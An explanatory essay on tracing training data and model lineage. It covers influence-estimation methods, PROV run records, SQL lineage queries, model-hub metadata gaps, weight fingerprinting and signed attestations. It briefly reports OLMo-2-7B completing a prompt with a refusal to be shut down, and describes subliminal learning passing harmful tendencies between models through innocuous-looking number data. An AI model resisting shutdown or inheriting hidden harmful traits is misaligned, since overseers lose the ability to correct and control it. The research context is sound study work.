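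*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest pretraining test among these studies, with models of 286 million to 1.38 billion weights. For each of many overlapping subsets of the data, the method learns a small correction to the model's internal activations that imitates the effect of training on that subset. To explain an output, it applies all the corrections and looks for a small set of examples that would account for the changes. This took 9.9 hours on one GPU for 500 outputs of the largest model.

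STRIDE had the best scores in the comparison, but they were only 0.16 to 0.18, so it is hard to put much weight on single results. In one example, the open model OLMo-2-7B completed the words "When humans try to shut me down, I will" with a refusal to be shut down. STRIDE ranked advice for federal contractors during a government shutdown as the most influential text. Dagli and colleagues present this as a finding about where the defiance came from. The overlap between "shut me down" and "shutdown" seems at least as likely to explain the match, and only retraining the model without the document would settle the question.

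Such checks take a lot of computing time even for small models. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, retraining to validate the attributions took about 5,700 GPU-hours. Without a check, a lender could try several methods and report only the one with the lowest estimate of the disputed data's influence. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns of this kind of selection. An auditor should therefore choose at least two methods before seeing any results.

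### One passage, measured directly

Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, measured the effect of a single example instead of estimating it. They trained a 124-million-weight GPT-2 32 times, once for each combination of eight random seeds and four conditions. The four runs that shared a seed were identical bit for bit until step 200 of 9,536. At that step, three of the runs each received a different 194-token passage in one of the batch's 256 rows, and the fourth was left unchanged. Two of the passages were ordinary prose and the third was random characters.

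Fifty steps later, a model that had seen one of the prose passages predicted that passage better than a model that had seen the other. The difference in loss was about 0.04, and it appeared for both passages in all eight seeds. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect the difference.

This is fairly good evidence that the effect faded for one passage, because the final test could have detected a difference of 0.025. For the other passage, the test could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.079, nearly twice the original effect, so the result is weak evidence of whether the effect faded.

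The weights did not return to the values they would have had without the alteration. By the end, the distance between an altered run and its unaltered counterpart was 44% of the distance between two runs with different seeds. The row changed the weights, so a lineage that includes it is correct. But the change had almost no detectable effect on how well the model predicted other text. The same may often be true of a row that the program uses once, early in a long run. Ben's row in a small lending model is different because the program uses it at every step.

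### Looking for the source of a fact

Auditors will often want to know where a language model learned a particular statement. Researchers can test a suspected source by removing it from the training data and checking whether the model still learns the statement.

Sindlinger and colleagues filtered facts out of the training data for models trained on up to 5.6 billion text tokens. For a fact such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, they removed the sentences that mentioned both names, and for less common names also those that mentioned just one. A model trained on Wikipedia gave the correct answer for 20.5% of the facts its data covered, and the filtering lowered this by only 3.2 percentage points. Most of the model's correct answers therefore did not depend on the sentences one would naturally cite as their source.

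They then looked at facts that only the unfiltered model had learned. Among the ten sentences that each influence method ranked highest, at most 26% mentioned both names in the fact, or at most 35% for a model trained on a different collection of texts. Most of the others mentioned only one. Fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." also ranked high, probably because the methods adjust for gradient size, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

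These percentages may understate the methods' accuracy. For rarer names, the model lost the fact when text that included the sentences with only one name was removed, so some of the sentences counted as misses may have influenced the output. The methods did much better on some points of grammar. For the pattern in "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten sentences were of the right kind.

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested attribution methods on invented facts, so that the sources were known. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, on documents about made-up functions, such as one that always returns the same value. They then used each method to look for the documents that had taught the model a given answer. When each fact appeared in only one document, TRAK found about 90% of the right documents.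 With 50 documents per fact, it found less than 10%, and EK-FAC's share fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents phrased like the question reduced TRAK's result to almost zero. An ordinary keyword search did well throughout, helped by the functions' distinctive names.

The usual training loss causes part of the problem. If the model predicts a word with probability p, this loss multiplies the gradient for that word by 1 − p, so a fact that the model has learned well produces almost no gradient. Yu and colleagues used a loss without this factor and scored each document only by its most relevant words. Together, these changes raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points.

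However, finding the right documents and measuring their influence are slightly different tasks. If 50 documents state the same fact, removing any one of them probably changes nothing, so a score near zero may correctly estimate its individual effect. Ben's consents are related to his training row in the same way. An auditor needs all 50 documents to trace the source of a statement, but needs the low score to judge whether a single publisher's withdrawal would change the answer.

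### Matching the text

A simpler way to trace an answer is to search the training data for the same words. OLMoTrace (Liu and colleagues, 2025), a tool for the open OLMo models, finds passages of a model's answer that appear word for word in its training text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026) describes an exact-match search by the same group that takes an average of 4.5 seconds per query. That is fast enough to check every answer, which MAGIC can't do. The search requires access to the training data, but not to the model's weights or checkpoints.

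Exact matching fails when a model renames the variables in a piece of code, so Gurioli and colleagues search in two stages. First, a small model converts the code into a list of numbers, which is used to retrieve the 100 files with the most similar lists. Then a plagiarism-detection method called Winnowing ranks those files. It removes spaces and comments, converts every run of five characters into a number, keeps the smallest of every four consecutive numbers, and compares the numbers kept from each file with those kept from the model's code.

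The test used fragments taken directly from files in the collection, with some names replaced by random strings. For fragments of at least 60 tokens, the combination ranked the correct file up to 5.4% better than Winnowing alone. This shows that the system can find a known source, but not that it can trace code written by a model.

Text matching resembles where-provenance, since both point to a place that contains the value in question. But a text match shows only that the same words exist in the training data, not that the model copied them from there. The model may have learned a sentence from another copy, or put together a common phrase without drawing on any one source. Gurioli and colleagues say that a match doesn't show that the model memorized the matched file.

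Dagli and colleagues demonstrated the difference by adding copies of certain math problems to a model's fine-tuning data and then searching for the copies. AirRep, which compares the content of texts, was as successful with problems the model showed no sign of having memorized (94% of copies found) as with those it had memorized (90%).

LoGRA, a gradient-based method, found 62% of the copies, but only when Dagli and colleagues counted those with scores at either extreme. In one model, 12 of 45 copies had strongly negative scores, which would mean that training on a problem had made the model worse at solving it. The text match was therefore reliable evidence that the problem was in the data, but neither method reliably measured its effect on the model.

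### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Matching and keyword search can miss influential data that doesn't look like the behavior it causes. Suppose we add a second lender to the earlier example, one that has never dealt with Ben. It invents two applicants, with x = 3 and x = 5, and scores them with the first lender's model, which gives 1 and 1.67. It then trains its own one-weight model on these two rows and also gets w = 1/3.

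The second lender now refuses an applicant with x = 1. Its training data contains no defaults and doesn't mention Ben. But if the first lender had left Ben out, both models would have had a weight of 0.6 and the applicant would have received the loan. This is expected with a single weight, since any score from the first model is enough to calculate it.

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues found a similar effect in language models. They instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that contained anything other than numbers and fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on the rest. When asked for its favorite animal, the second model named the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before. Harmful tendencies were passed on in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations,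 such as 666.

The effect largely disappeared when the two models came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues also prove that if the two start from the same weights, a small enough training step on the first model's outputs, whatever their topic, can't move the second model away from the first. The trait can therefore lie in small regularities in the numbers rather than in their meaning, and these regularities affect only a model with nearly the same weights.

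Neither a text search nor a careful human reader would find any reference to owls in this data. A gradient-based method has a better chance in principle, because it compares effects on the weights instead of words. But each of the thousands of sequences presumably contributes very little, and these methods are weakest at adding up many small estimates.

The record of derivation is more useful here. If it lists the model that wrote the numbers and the base model it was built from, an auditor can see that the two models are related and test the one that wrote the numbers for the same trait.

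## Recording datasets, code and fine-tuning steps up to deployment

An auditor can connect a model to the model that generated its training data only if somebody recorded the connection. Developers usually keep such records for whole runs rather than individual rows of data. A *run* is one execution of a program, and its *run record* lists what the program read, what it produced and how the developer set it up.

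Database researchers call this *workflow provenance*. Amsterdamer, Davidson and colleagues point out in *Putting Lipstick on Pig* (2012) that it typically treats each step as a black box, so every output is recorded as depending on all of the step's inputs. This loses a lot of detail when the step is a query. For example, a run record of the lender's training query would connect Ben's training row to Dov's application, a connection that row-level lineage rules out. Treating model training as a black box loses almost no detail, because the lineage of a trained model is already the whole training set.

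A developer therefore needs both row-level lineage to find the training sets that contain Ben's row and run records to find the models and services that came from those sets.

### Entities, activities and agents

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, has a common vocabulary for such records called PROV. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines three basic types:

- An *entity* is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a dataset, a model file or a prompt.
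- An *activity* happens over a period of time and acts on entities, as a training run does.
- An *agent* is a person, organization or program that bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity.

The relation `used` links an activity to an entity it read, and `wasGeneratedBy` links an entity to the activity that produced it. `wasDerivedFrom` links an entity directly to an earlier entity it came from.

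Take the bank with the mortgage assistant. It fine-tunes a provider's base model, m0, on its own call transcripts, d1, and gets a new model, m1. In PROV's notation, the record of that run could look like this:

```
entity(m0)
entity(d1)
entity(m1)
entity(train_script_v12)
agent(ml_team)
activity(r1, 2026-03-02T09:00:00, 2026-03-02T17:00:00)
used(r1, m0, -)
used(r1, d1, -)
wasGeneratedBy(m1, r1, -)
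wasDerivedFrom(m1, m0)
wasDerivedFrom(m1, d1)
wasAssociatedWith(r1, ml_team, train_script_v12)
```

A dash marks a time that the bank left out. The last line names the team responsible and its *plan*, the steps it intended to follow. Here the plan is one version of the training script.

The two derivation lines state that an input affected an output, which the lines above them don't establish. A painter may mix a paint that never reaches the canvas, and W3C says that the finished painting would typically not count as derived from that paint. Similarly, a training program may read a file of test questions only to print a score. Under PROV, whoever writes the record decides whether an input affected the output.

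An entity is defined as having "fixed aspects", which matters for data that changes. W3C explains that a car in Boston and the same car in Cambridge may be two different entities. Likewise, a table of transcripts that grows every day should be recorded as a new entity for each training run, with its own saved *snapshot*. Otherwise d1 would refer to different data in March and in July, just as the lender's view did.

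A companion set of W3C rules helps an auditor find impossible records. An activity can use an entity only after that entity has been generated, and a derived entity must be newer than its source, so a record in which a model is its own ancestor fails the check. The check uses only the order of events that the relations imply, not recorded clock times, which may come from different time zones. The auditor has to compare those times separately.

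PROV also has a relation for the end of an entity's life, `wasInvalidatedBy`, after which no activity may use the entity. When customers withdraw permission for a dataset, the bank should instead record the withdrawal as a separate event and leave the entity valid for as long as the files exist. Otherwise, if someone at the bank trained on the files anyway, a truthful record of that run would break the rule, and that is the run an auditor most wants to find.

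### What each run record must hold

PROV leaves most of the detail to its users. For the bank's assistant, the chain continues beyond fine-tuning. The bank asks customers which of two answers they prefer and trains a *reward model* to predict those preferences. It then tunes the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. It may *merge* the result with other models by combining their weights without further training. *Quantization* stores the weights at lower precision so that the model needs less memory. Finally, the bank adds a *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the model receives with every request.

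| Step | Inputs to record | Other details to record |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare the transcripts | snapshot of the source data | code version, filters, rejected rows |
| Choose a base model | the model file | exact version, where the bank got it, license |
| Fine-tune | base checkpoint, data snapshot | code version, software and hardware, settings, random seed, order of the data |
| Collect preferences | the answers compared, the model that wrote them | instructions to the raters |
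| Train the reward model | preference data, starting checkpoint | as for fine-tuning |
| Tune with the reward model | assistant, reward model, practice prompts | as for fine-tuning |
| Merge | every parent model | method, each parent's share |
| Quantize | source checkpoint, any calibration text | method, precision |
| Approve | test set, test results | pass mark, who approved it, for what use |
| Deploy | model file, system prompt, document index, safety filters | serving software, sampling settings, start and end times, which users |
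| Answer a request | the user's message, retrieved passages | time, deployment, output |

For the code, many developers record a *commit*, the identifier that version-control software gives to a saved state of a project. A commit covers only the bank's own code, and it leaves out any edits not yet saved to the project when the run started. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) assembled a typical set of 48 open-source projects for building and running AI systems and found that it depends on 11,508 further packages. The bank should therefore save the whole *container image*, a file that bundles a program with the software it needs, and record the graphics driver separately.

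A developer who loses the random seed, which is easy to do, can't guess it later and so can't recreate the run. Cesarano and Monperrus make the stronger claim that two training runs with the same procedure give different weights, so the run record is the only authoritative account of how a model was made. This is too strong for small models, since Speck and Shepard kept runs identical bit for bit, but it is still a good reason not to count on recreating a missing record.

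Some components work only in pairs. An adapter needs the exact base checkpoint it was trained on. A document index needs the *embedding model* that converted its documents into lists of numbers for searching. If the bank updates the embedding model but not the index, the assistant will retrieve worse passages without any error message. Cesarano and Monperrus note that no existing manifest lists such pairings and no software enforces them.

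They also warn that a quantized model often keeps the original's name, although its answers can differ, so each version needs its own identifier. They want the lineage to include approval decisions, because changing a safety test's pass mark can change which checkpoint the bank deploys, even if all the training inputs stay the same.

#### Requests

An auditor investigating a customer's complaint has to start from a single answer the assistant gave. Suppose the assistant's answers get worse during two weeks in which the bank re-indexed its documents, tightened a safety filter and edited the system prompt. In Cesarano and Monperrus's version of this example, response times and error rates look normal. The bank can link an answer to one of the three changes only if it logged the versions in use for each request. Cesarano and Monperrus write that mainstream serving software doesn't log them.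 A simple remedy is to create a new deployment record for every such change and store its identifier with each request.

The log also has to balance evidence against privacy. Ojewale and colleagues wrote a small library that stores only a *hash* (a short code computed from the text) of each request and response, plus an optional preview. The bank can check a customer's copy of a conversation against the hash. Nobody can recover the words from the hash, though, so in case the customer has no copy, the bank needs the full text in a second log with stricter access. The student loan company Earnest must also keep a full log, which is far easier for a table of figures than for conversations.

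### Finding every service that descends from a dataset

With these records in a database, one query can find everything that descends from a dataset. Three tables are enough:

```sql
CREATE TABLE runs (
  id text PRIMARY KEY, step text,
  code_commit text, environment text, settings text
);
CREATE TABLE artifacts (
  id text PRIMARY KEY, kind text, name text,
  made_by text REFERENCES runs
);
CREATE TABLE inputs (
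  run text REFERENCES runs,
  artifact text REFERENCES artifacts
);
```

An *artifact* is any dataset, model or deployed service. The column `made_by` corresponds to PROV's `wasGeneratedBy`, and each row of `inputs` corresponds to `used`.

Suppose the bank trains the reward model w1 on the customers' ratings (dataset d2) and uses w1 to turn m1 into m2. A quantized copy of m2 runs the mortgage chat. An employee also uses m2 to generate practice questions and answers, fine-tunes the base model on them, and deploys the result to help branch staff. Model m1 still runs a document search.

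| id | kind | name | made_by |
|---|---|---|---|
| m0 | model | provider's base model | |
| d1 | dataset | call transcripts | |
| d2 | dataset | customer ratings | |
| m1 | model | fine-tuned assistant | r1 |
| w1 | model | reward model | r2 |
| m2 | model | assistant tuned on ratings | r3 |
| q1 | model | quantized assistant | r4 |
| s1 | dataset | practice questions and answers | r5 |
| m3 | model | staff model | r6 |
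| e1 | endpoint | mortgage chat | r7 |
| e2 | endpoint | staff helper | r8 |
| e3 | endpoint | document search | r9 |

An *endpoint* is the address at which other software reaches a deployed model. The `inputs` table has one row for each input of a run, which this list groups by run:

| Run | Step | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| r1 | fine-tune | m0, d1 |
| r2 | train reward model | m0, d2 |
| r3 | tune with reward model | m1, w1 |
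| r4 | quantize | m2 |
| r5 | write practice data | m2 |
| r6 | fine-tune | m0, s1 |
| r7 | deploy | q1 |
| r8 | deploy | m3 |
| r9 | deploy | m1 |

Customers now withdraw the ratings, and the bank wants to know which services to check:

```sql
WITH RECURSIVE exposed AS (
  SELECT id FROM artifacts WHERE id = 'd2'
  UNION
  SELECT a.id
  FROM exposed e
  JOIN inputs i ON i.artifact = e.id
  JOIN artifacts a ON a.made_by = i.run
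)
SELECT a.id, a.name
FROM exposed e
JOIN artifacts a ON a.id = e.id
WHERE a.kind = 'endpoint';
```

The query starts a list with d2. In each round, it finds the runs that used something added in the round before and adds whatever those runs produced:

| Round | Runs found | Added to the list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | r2 | w1 |
| 2 | r3 | m2 |
| 3 | r4, r5 | q1, s1 |
| 4 | r6, r7 | m3, e1 |
| 5 | r8 | e2 |

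No run used e1 or e2, so the sixth round adds nothing and the query stops. The keyword UNION discards anything that is already on the list, so even a loop in the records couldn't keep the query running forever. The last four lines of the query keep only the endpoints:

| id | name |
|---|---|
| e1 | mortgage chat |
| e2 | staff helper |

The staff helper would be easy to miss by hand because its own training data contains no ratings, and the connection goes through a reward model, a tuned assistant and a set of practice questions. Tracing the same links backward from e2 leads to eight artifacts, including all three that came from outside (m0, d1 and d2).

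#### What the answer means

The query returns the services that the ratings *may* have affected, so the bank at least knows which two services to test. Finding out whether the mortgage chat would answer any customer differently without the ratings requires retraining or an influence estimate.

The query also assumes that if B comes from A and C comes from B, then C comes from A. W3C deliberately left this assumption out of PROV. In a 2013 message to a user, Paul Groth wrote that the working group couldn't agree on it because it doesn't obviously hold in some examples. For instance, the bank might copy the ratings into a larger file, and a later run might remove every row that came from them. The cleaned file would contain nothing from d2, but the query would still list everything made from that file. Row-level lineage of the cleaning step would show that no data from d2 reached those artifacts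 through the cleaned file. Groth advised users who need derivations to carry through a whole chain to define their own relation, which is in effect what this query does.

The answer also depends on how finely the bank divides its work into runs. If it recorded r1 to r4 as a single nightly job, every output of the job would seem to depend on every input. The older model m1 would then appear to depend on the ratings, and the query would also list the document search. Each run should therefore cover one separable step.

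False alarms of this kind lead the bank to run some unnecessary tests. Gaps in the records are worse because they make a service look safe. If the employee who created the practice questions had saved them without naming the run that produced them, `made_by` would be blank for s1 and the staff helper would disappear from the result. All three endpoints also descend from m0, and the bank doesn't know what data the provider trained m0 on. So the bank can say that the document search has no recorded connection to the ratings, but it can't rule out that the provider obtained a copy of them.

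### What current tools store

Many developers use an *experiment tracker*, such as MLflow or Weights & Biases. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, these programs save each run's settings, dataset references, hardware and software details, and test results. If a dataset reference is just a folder name, someone can later change the files in that folder. Tools such as DVC avoid this by giving each saved version of a dataset a permanent reference.

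*Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* finds that trackers cover dataset versions, model versions and common settings, but aren't built to record preprocessing steps or why a developer chose certain features. It uses another library, yProv4ML, which writes its records in PROV format. The paper tests a record by repeating the saved steps for a linear regression in a spreadsheet. Removing empty values, rescaling the data and fitting the line gave the same formula as the original program. This is a good way to check whether a record is complete, but it works only for models small enough to rebuild.

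MLflow2PROV, a tool by Schlegel and Sattler (2023), combines a project's MLflow records and code history into a PROV graph, so an auditor can query the code and the run together. The graph can't include anything that neither source recorded.

Large projects rarely run under one tracker. Souza, Azevedo and colleagues (2021), in *Workflow Provenance in the Lifecycle of Scientific Machine Learning*, worked with oil industry teams that each had their own scripts and databases, with no single program coordinating them. They added recording commands to the separate workflows and combined the results in PROV-ML, an extension of PROV. A geologist could then trace a trained model back to find which oil field its training images came from, or how strictly somebody had filtered out noise. On a cluster with 946 graphics processors, recording added less than 1% to the running time, far less than ProvQML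 adds by logging every row's gradient.

Trackers usually leave out human decisions, but Ojewale and colleagues record them in the same log as technical events. Their library adds an entry when fine-tuning starts, when the program saves a checkpoint, or when a developer registers a dataset. The dataset entry includes its version, origin and number of rows. Managers use a separate command to record an approval, an exception to a rule or a formal statement, and their reasons for it. In the bank's case, a reviewer could find the version and its approvals by filtering the log by deployment and date, but would still have to interview staff to learn why the customer got bad advice. Ojewale and colleagues describe this case as an illustration and haven't tested the log in a working bank.

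Their common format gives each entry one field for a model and one for a dataset, so a merge of three models has to list its parents in a free-text field, where the recursive query can't follow them. A bank that adopts the format should keep a separate table of inputs, like the one above. For models from outside providers, Ojewale and colleagues suggest that the provider could publish a signed reference to an entry in its own log, along with a few details that are safe to disclose. The bank's record of m0 would then point to that entry, even if the provider kept its training data secret.

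### Missing lineage on public model hubs

Many developers get their base models from Hugging Face, a public hub that had about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026. A developer who uploads a model there can name its parent in the `base_model` field. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) points out that the field is optional and that nobody verifies it. The paper cites an earlier count in which more than 60% of the hub's models had no documented parent.

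*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that, of 1,922,385 models, 29.6% have a recorded base model and 7.1% have a recorded training dataset. A missing base model isn't always a gap in the record, because some developers train from scratch. Missing datasets are harder to excuse, since practically every model has training data somewhere in its history.

Some of the missing information is in the *model card*, the description that accompanies a model. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) used 2,055 test cases in which the base model was known but the metadata field had been removed. A simple search for model names in the card found the correct one in 54.3% of cases. The share is probably lower for the rest of the hub, where perhaps nobody knew or stated the base model.

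A record that names a model's parent can also mislead if it omits how the developer changed the parent. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) calls such cases "lineage mirages". The missing information matters to an auditor because fine-tuning adds training data that must be traced, while quantization usually does not. The paper proposes predicting the missing labels from a model's other metadata, with an accuracy of up to 98.9% depending on the field. This may be accurate enough for statistics about the whole hub, but an auditor examining one model still has to check a predicted label, and the record should mark it as a prediction.

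Developers find these gaps hard to work around. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, surveyed 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 who use them in software:

| | Publishers | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Trace lineage beyond the immediate parent | 27.9% | 31.4% |
| Find the information scattered across platforms | 54.0% | 42.1% |
| Find base models that their creators didn't document | 40.0% | 45.3% |
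| Check a base model by auditing it or inspecting its weights | 24.0% | 14.7% |

Only about 7% of the invited publishers and 5% of the invited users took part, and those who did may care more about documentation than most. Even so, only 22% of the publishers said that they fully document more than four fifths of their models. The most common reason for incomplete documentation was lack of time, and few mentioned trade secrets. Part of the problem is that publishers mostly describe their training settings in a general introduction to the project, while users most often expect a separate configuration file that they can run.

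When a base model turns out to have a flaw, both groups mostly test their own software instead of tracing what it depends on. Testing is sensible if the flaw is easy to trigger, but it doesn't help if the developer had no right to the data, because the model's behavior may not show that.

In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned images that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. It recommended withdrawing the models trained on the collection where feasible. Cesarano and Monperrus note that no software linked the dataset to the models derived from it, so nobody could list them all. The recursive query to find them is simple, but the rows it needs were spread across many organizations or had never existed.

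#### Models that change without notice

A company that uses a model over the internet never receives the weights. The provider can replace the model without changing its name, and the customer's records will look the same before and after. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a study in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months. A bank should ask for a dated version and store its name with each request. It can also send the same test questions every day and compare the answers, which may show that something changed but not what. Once the provider retires the model, the bank can no longer repeat a disputed request.

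### Recovering a missing parent from the weights

An auditor who has a model's weights can sometimes use them in place of a missing record. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so a model stays measurably similar to its parent. In July 2025, an anonymous group compared Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group measured how widely certain weights were spread in each layer, and the two models' measurements had a correlation of 0.927. Huawei denied that its model came from Alibaba's. Bin Adil and Aamir recall that people argued about this number for days until they saw it next to the figures for unrelated models, which were about 0.3 to 0.7.

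Bin Adil and Aamir's own tool, modelDNA, reads samples from the same positions in each model and compares them with samples from 37 known base models. It needs at most 300 MB of a 15 GB model. In a test with 15 models, it found the right parent for all 13 that had one among the candidates, and none of the 107 wrong pairings reached its threshold for a match. The test was small, and they acknowledge that someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat such methods.

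Merged models can even reveal their recipe. Suppose a base model has two weights, 1.00 and 2.00. One developer's fine-tuning changes them to 1.02 and 2.00, and another's changes them to 1.00 and 2.03. A merged model has 1.012 and 2.012. Subtracting the base leaves only the changes:

| Model | Change in first weight | Change in second weight |
|---|---|---|
| First fine-tuned model | 0.02 | 0 |
| Second fine-tuned model | 0 | 0.03 |
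| Merged model | 0.012 | 0.012 |

The merged model therefore consists of 60% of the first model (0.6 × 0.02 = 0.012) and 40% of the second (0.4 × 0.03 = 0.012). Without the subtraction, the parents look almost identical and the calculation gives unreliable shares. Bin Adil and Aamir apply the same method to about half a million sampled weights per layer type and find the best-fitting shares that add up to 1. For one public merge with a known recipe, their estimates were within 0.011 of the true shares. The method only works if the parents are among the candidates tested, so it can't identify a parent that nobody has published.

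Comparing weights also can't detect *distillation*, in which a developer trains one model to imitate another's outputs, because the new model inherits none of the other's weights. In the bank's case, the comparison would correctly identify m0 as the parent of the staff model but would not reveal m2, which wrote the practice questions. The bank would need the record of run r5 to know that the withdrawn ratings might have reached the staff model.

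## Checking that the record is true

Database provenance assumes an honest recorder. The software that annotates Ben's training row with a2·o2·(c2 + c3) has no reason to leave out c3, but the bank with the mortgage assistant might have reasons to leave data out of its record, for example if it fine-tuned the assistant on transcripts it had no right to use.

The bank's provenance records can fail in three ways. Someone can *alter* a true entry later, for example by removing the customer ratings from a run's listed inputs after complaints arrive. An entry can be *false when made*, as when an employee records the cleaned transcripts but trains on the raw ones. Or a record can *leave inputs out*, because the run also read a file that nobody listed. Cryptography works well against later alterations. False and incomplete entries are much harder to catch, because the bank's own computers write the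 record.

### Hashes and append-only logs

With a standard hash function such as SHA-256, changing one character of a file completely changes its hash, and no published method can produce two different files with the same hash. If the bank records the hash of its transcripts, d1, in March, an auditor can check in July whether a given file is the same d1 that the bank had in March.

That doesn't protect the note itself, since anyone who swaps the file can also replace the hash. An *append-only log* makes this harder, because each entry contains the hash of the entry before it:

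| Entry | Content | Hash of previous entry | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | registered dataset d1 | none | 5e… |
| 2 | run r1 read m0 and d1 | 5e… | a3… |
| 3 | manager approved m1 | a3… | 71… |

If someone edits entry 2 to hide d1, the entry's hash changes from a3… and no longer matches the one in entry 3. To cover up the edit, they have to recompute entry 3 and every entry after it.

The *AuditWeave* library keeps a log of this kind. In 2,000 trials with edited, reordered, deleted or inserted entries, its check found every alteration, as expected from the mathematics. Writing an entry took about 22 microseconds, and checking a log of 100,000 entries took 1.2 seconds.

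But whoever controls the storage can change an entry and recompute the whole hash chain. They can also cut off the newest entries, since what remains is still a valid chain. To guard against both, the record keeper can regularly deposit the latest hash with an outsider. If the bank sends that hash to a regulator every night, the bank can secretly rewrite only the current day's entries. *AuditWeave* leaves this step to future work.

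### Signed attestations

An *attestation* is a signed statement about how an artifact was made, tied to the artifact by its hash. The signer uses a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose attestations for training runs, built from two existing tools for software security. One is in-toto, a format for signed statements about the steps of a pipeline. The other is Sigstore, which ties a signature to an identity, such as a work account, and enters it in a public log. In simplified form, the bank's attestation for its fine-tuning run could look like this:

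```
subject     m1             sha256: 9f2c...
claims      base model     m0, sha256: 41d0...
            data           d1, sha256: c77a...
            code           train_script_v12, commit 5be1...
            environment    container image, sha256: 08e3...
            settings       sha256: b640...
signed by   the bank's machine-learning team
```

An auditor can check it in four steps:

1. Hash the model file in service and compare it with the subject. A match shows that the claims are about this exact file, not another one with the same name.
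2. Check the signature. This shows that someone with the team's key made these claims, and that nobody has changed them since.
3. Find the signature in the public log. Its date shows that the bank didn't write the claims after the complaint arrived.
4. Ask for d1 and hash it. If the hash matches, the auditor has the file that the bank named.

Passing all four checks doesn't show that the program trained on d1, because the bank could train on something else and sign the same statement. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that in-toto and similar frameworks only move the problem from the artifact to whoever signs for it. For example, an attacker who takes over a training cluster can release a poisoned model with a valid attestation. A signature still makes lying riskier, because the bank can't easily disown the statement later.

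With a single hash of d1, the auditor also needs the whole file to check whether one customer's transcript is in it. The bank can avoid this with a *Merkle tree*, which it builds by hashing each row, then hashing the hashes in pairs, and repeating until one hash remains. With 100,000 rows, the bank can prove that a row is in the dataset by revealing that row and about 17 hashes. To prove that a row is absent, it needs something more, such as a tree with the rows in sorted order.

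Tan and colleagues would put these checks in a gate that every model or dataset must pass before the bank uses it. In their example, a team downloads a model from a public hub. The model has no signing identity, and its file format allows hidden code to run when someone opens the file. The gate quarantines the model and records what is missing. The design is sensible, but they have only planned its evaluation. Many of the 44 studies covered by the literature review *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* also propose architectures or prototypes, and fewer test them in realistic production settings.

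### A training platform that observes the run

It is harder for the bank to lie about a run that somebody else carries out. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, built a training platform on this principle. A developer uploads a dataset, a model and settings through a restricted interface, and can't run any other code on the platform. The platform then:

1. copies the files into an isolated container and trains the model,
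2. records the settings, the software environment and the computing resources used,
3. hashes the inputs and outputs,
4. signs an in-toto record that links them,
5. writes and signs an *AI bill of materials*, an inventory of what went into the model, in a standard format called CycloneDX.

Anyone can send the platform a file and the signed record to check whether the file is the one from the run. The platform also guards against false entries and omitted inputs by writing the record itself and choosing which files the program can read.

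Producing the bill of materials took 0.35 to 0.39 seconds on average, whether training lasted 13 seconds or 231, so the overhead fell from 3% to 0.2% of training time. But these tests varied only the number of passes over the data, which doesn't change how much there is to hash, so they are little help in estimating the overhead for a dataset of many terabytes.

Vandendriessche and colleagues say that the platform reliably detects unauthorized changes. Their security evaluation analyzes possible attacks and defenses but gives no count of attacks tried and caught. A change to a file after the platform hashed it would show up, but an attacker who stole the signing key or broke out of the container could still produce false records. The platform also accepts poisoned data if the format is valid.

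Developers give up a lot of freedom in return. The prototype runs only fixed TensorFlow workflows for classification and regression, so the bank couldn't fine-tune its assistant on it. Each bill covers one training run, and the platform doesn't yet link the bills into a chain.

The auditor also has to trust whoever operates the platform, and Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a consumer protection agency could back the platform. *Trusted hardware* is an alternative that would let developers run more of their own code. A chip runs the program in a protected area and signs a statement about what it ran. This is fast (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*), but the auditor then has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

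### Repeating the computation

An auditor who doesn't want to trust anyone's signature can repeat a step and compare the hash of the result with the recorded one. This works for many parts of a pipeline, such as preparing data or quantizing a finished model. Cesarano and Monperrus recommend checking those steps by hash, so that only the training step depends on an attestation.

Repeating a training run usually gives slightly different weights, because computers round sums and may add the same numbers in a different order. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, adds the other 0.4 and gets 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

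Graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums into many parts and add them in parallel. The order of addition can depend on the chip model, the number of chips, the software version, and which part finishes first. In training, each step starts from the previous step's weights, so tiny differences build up.

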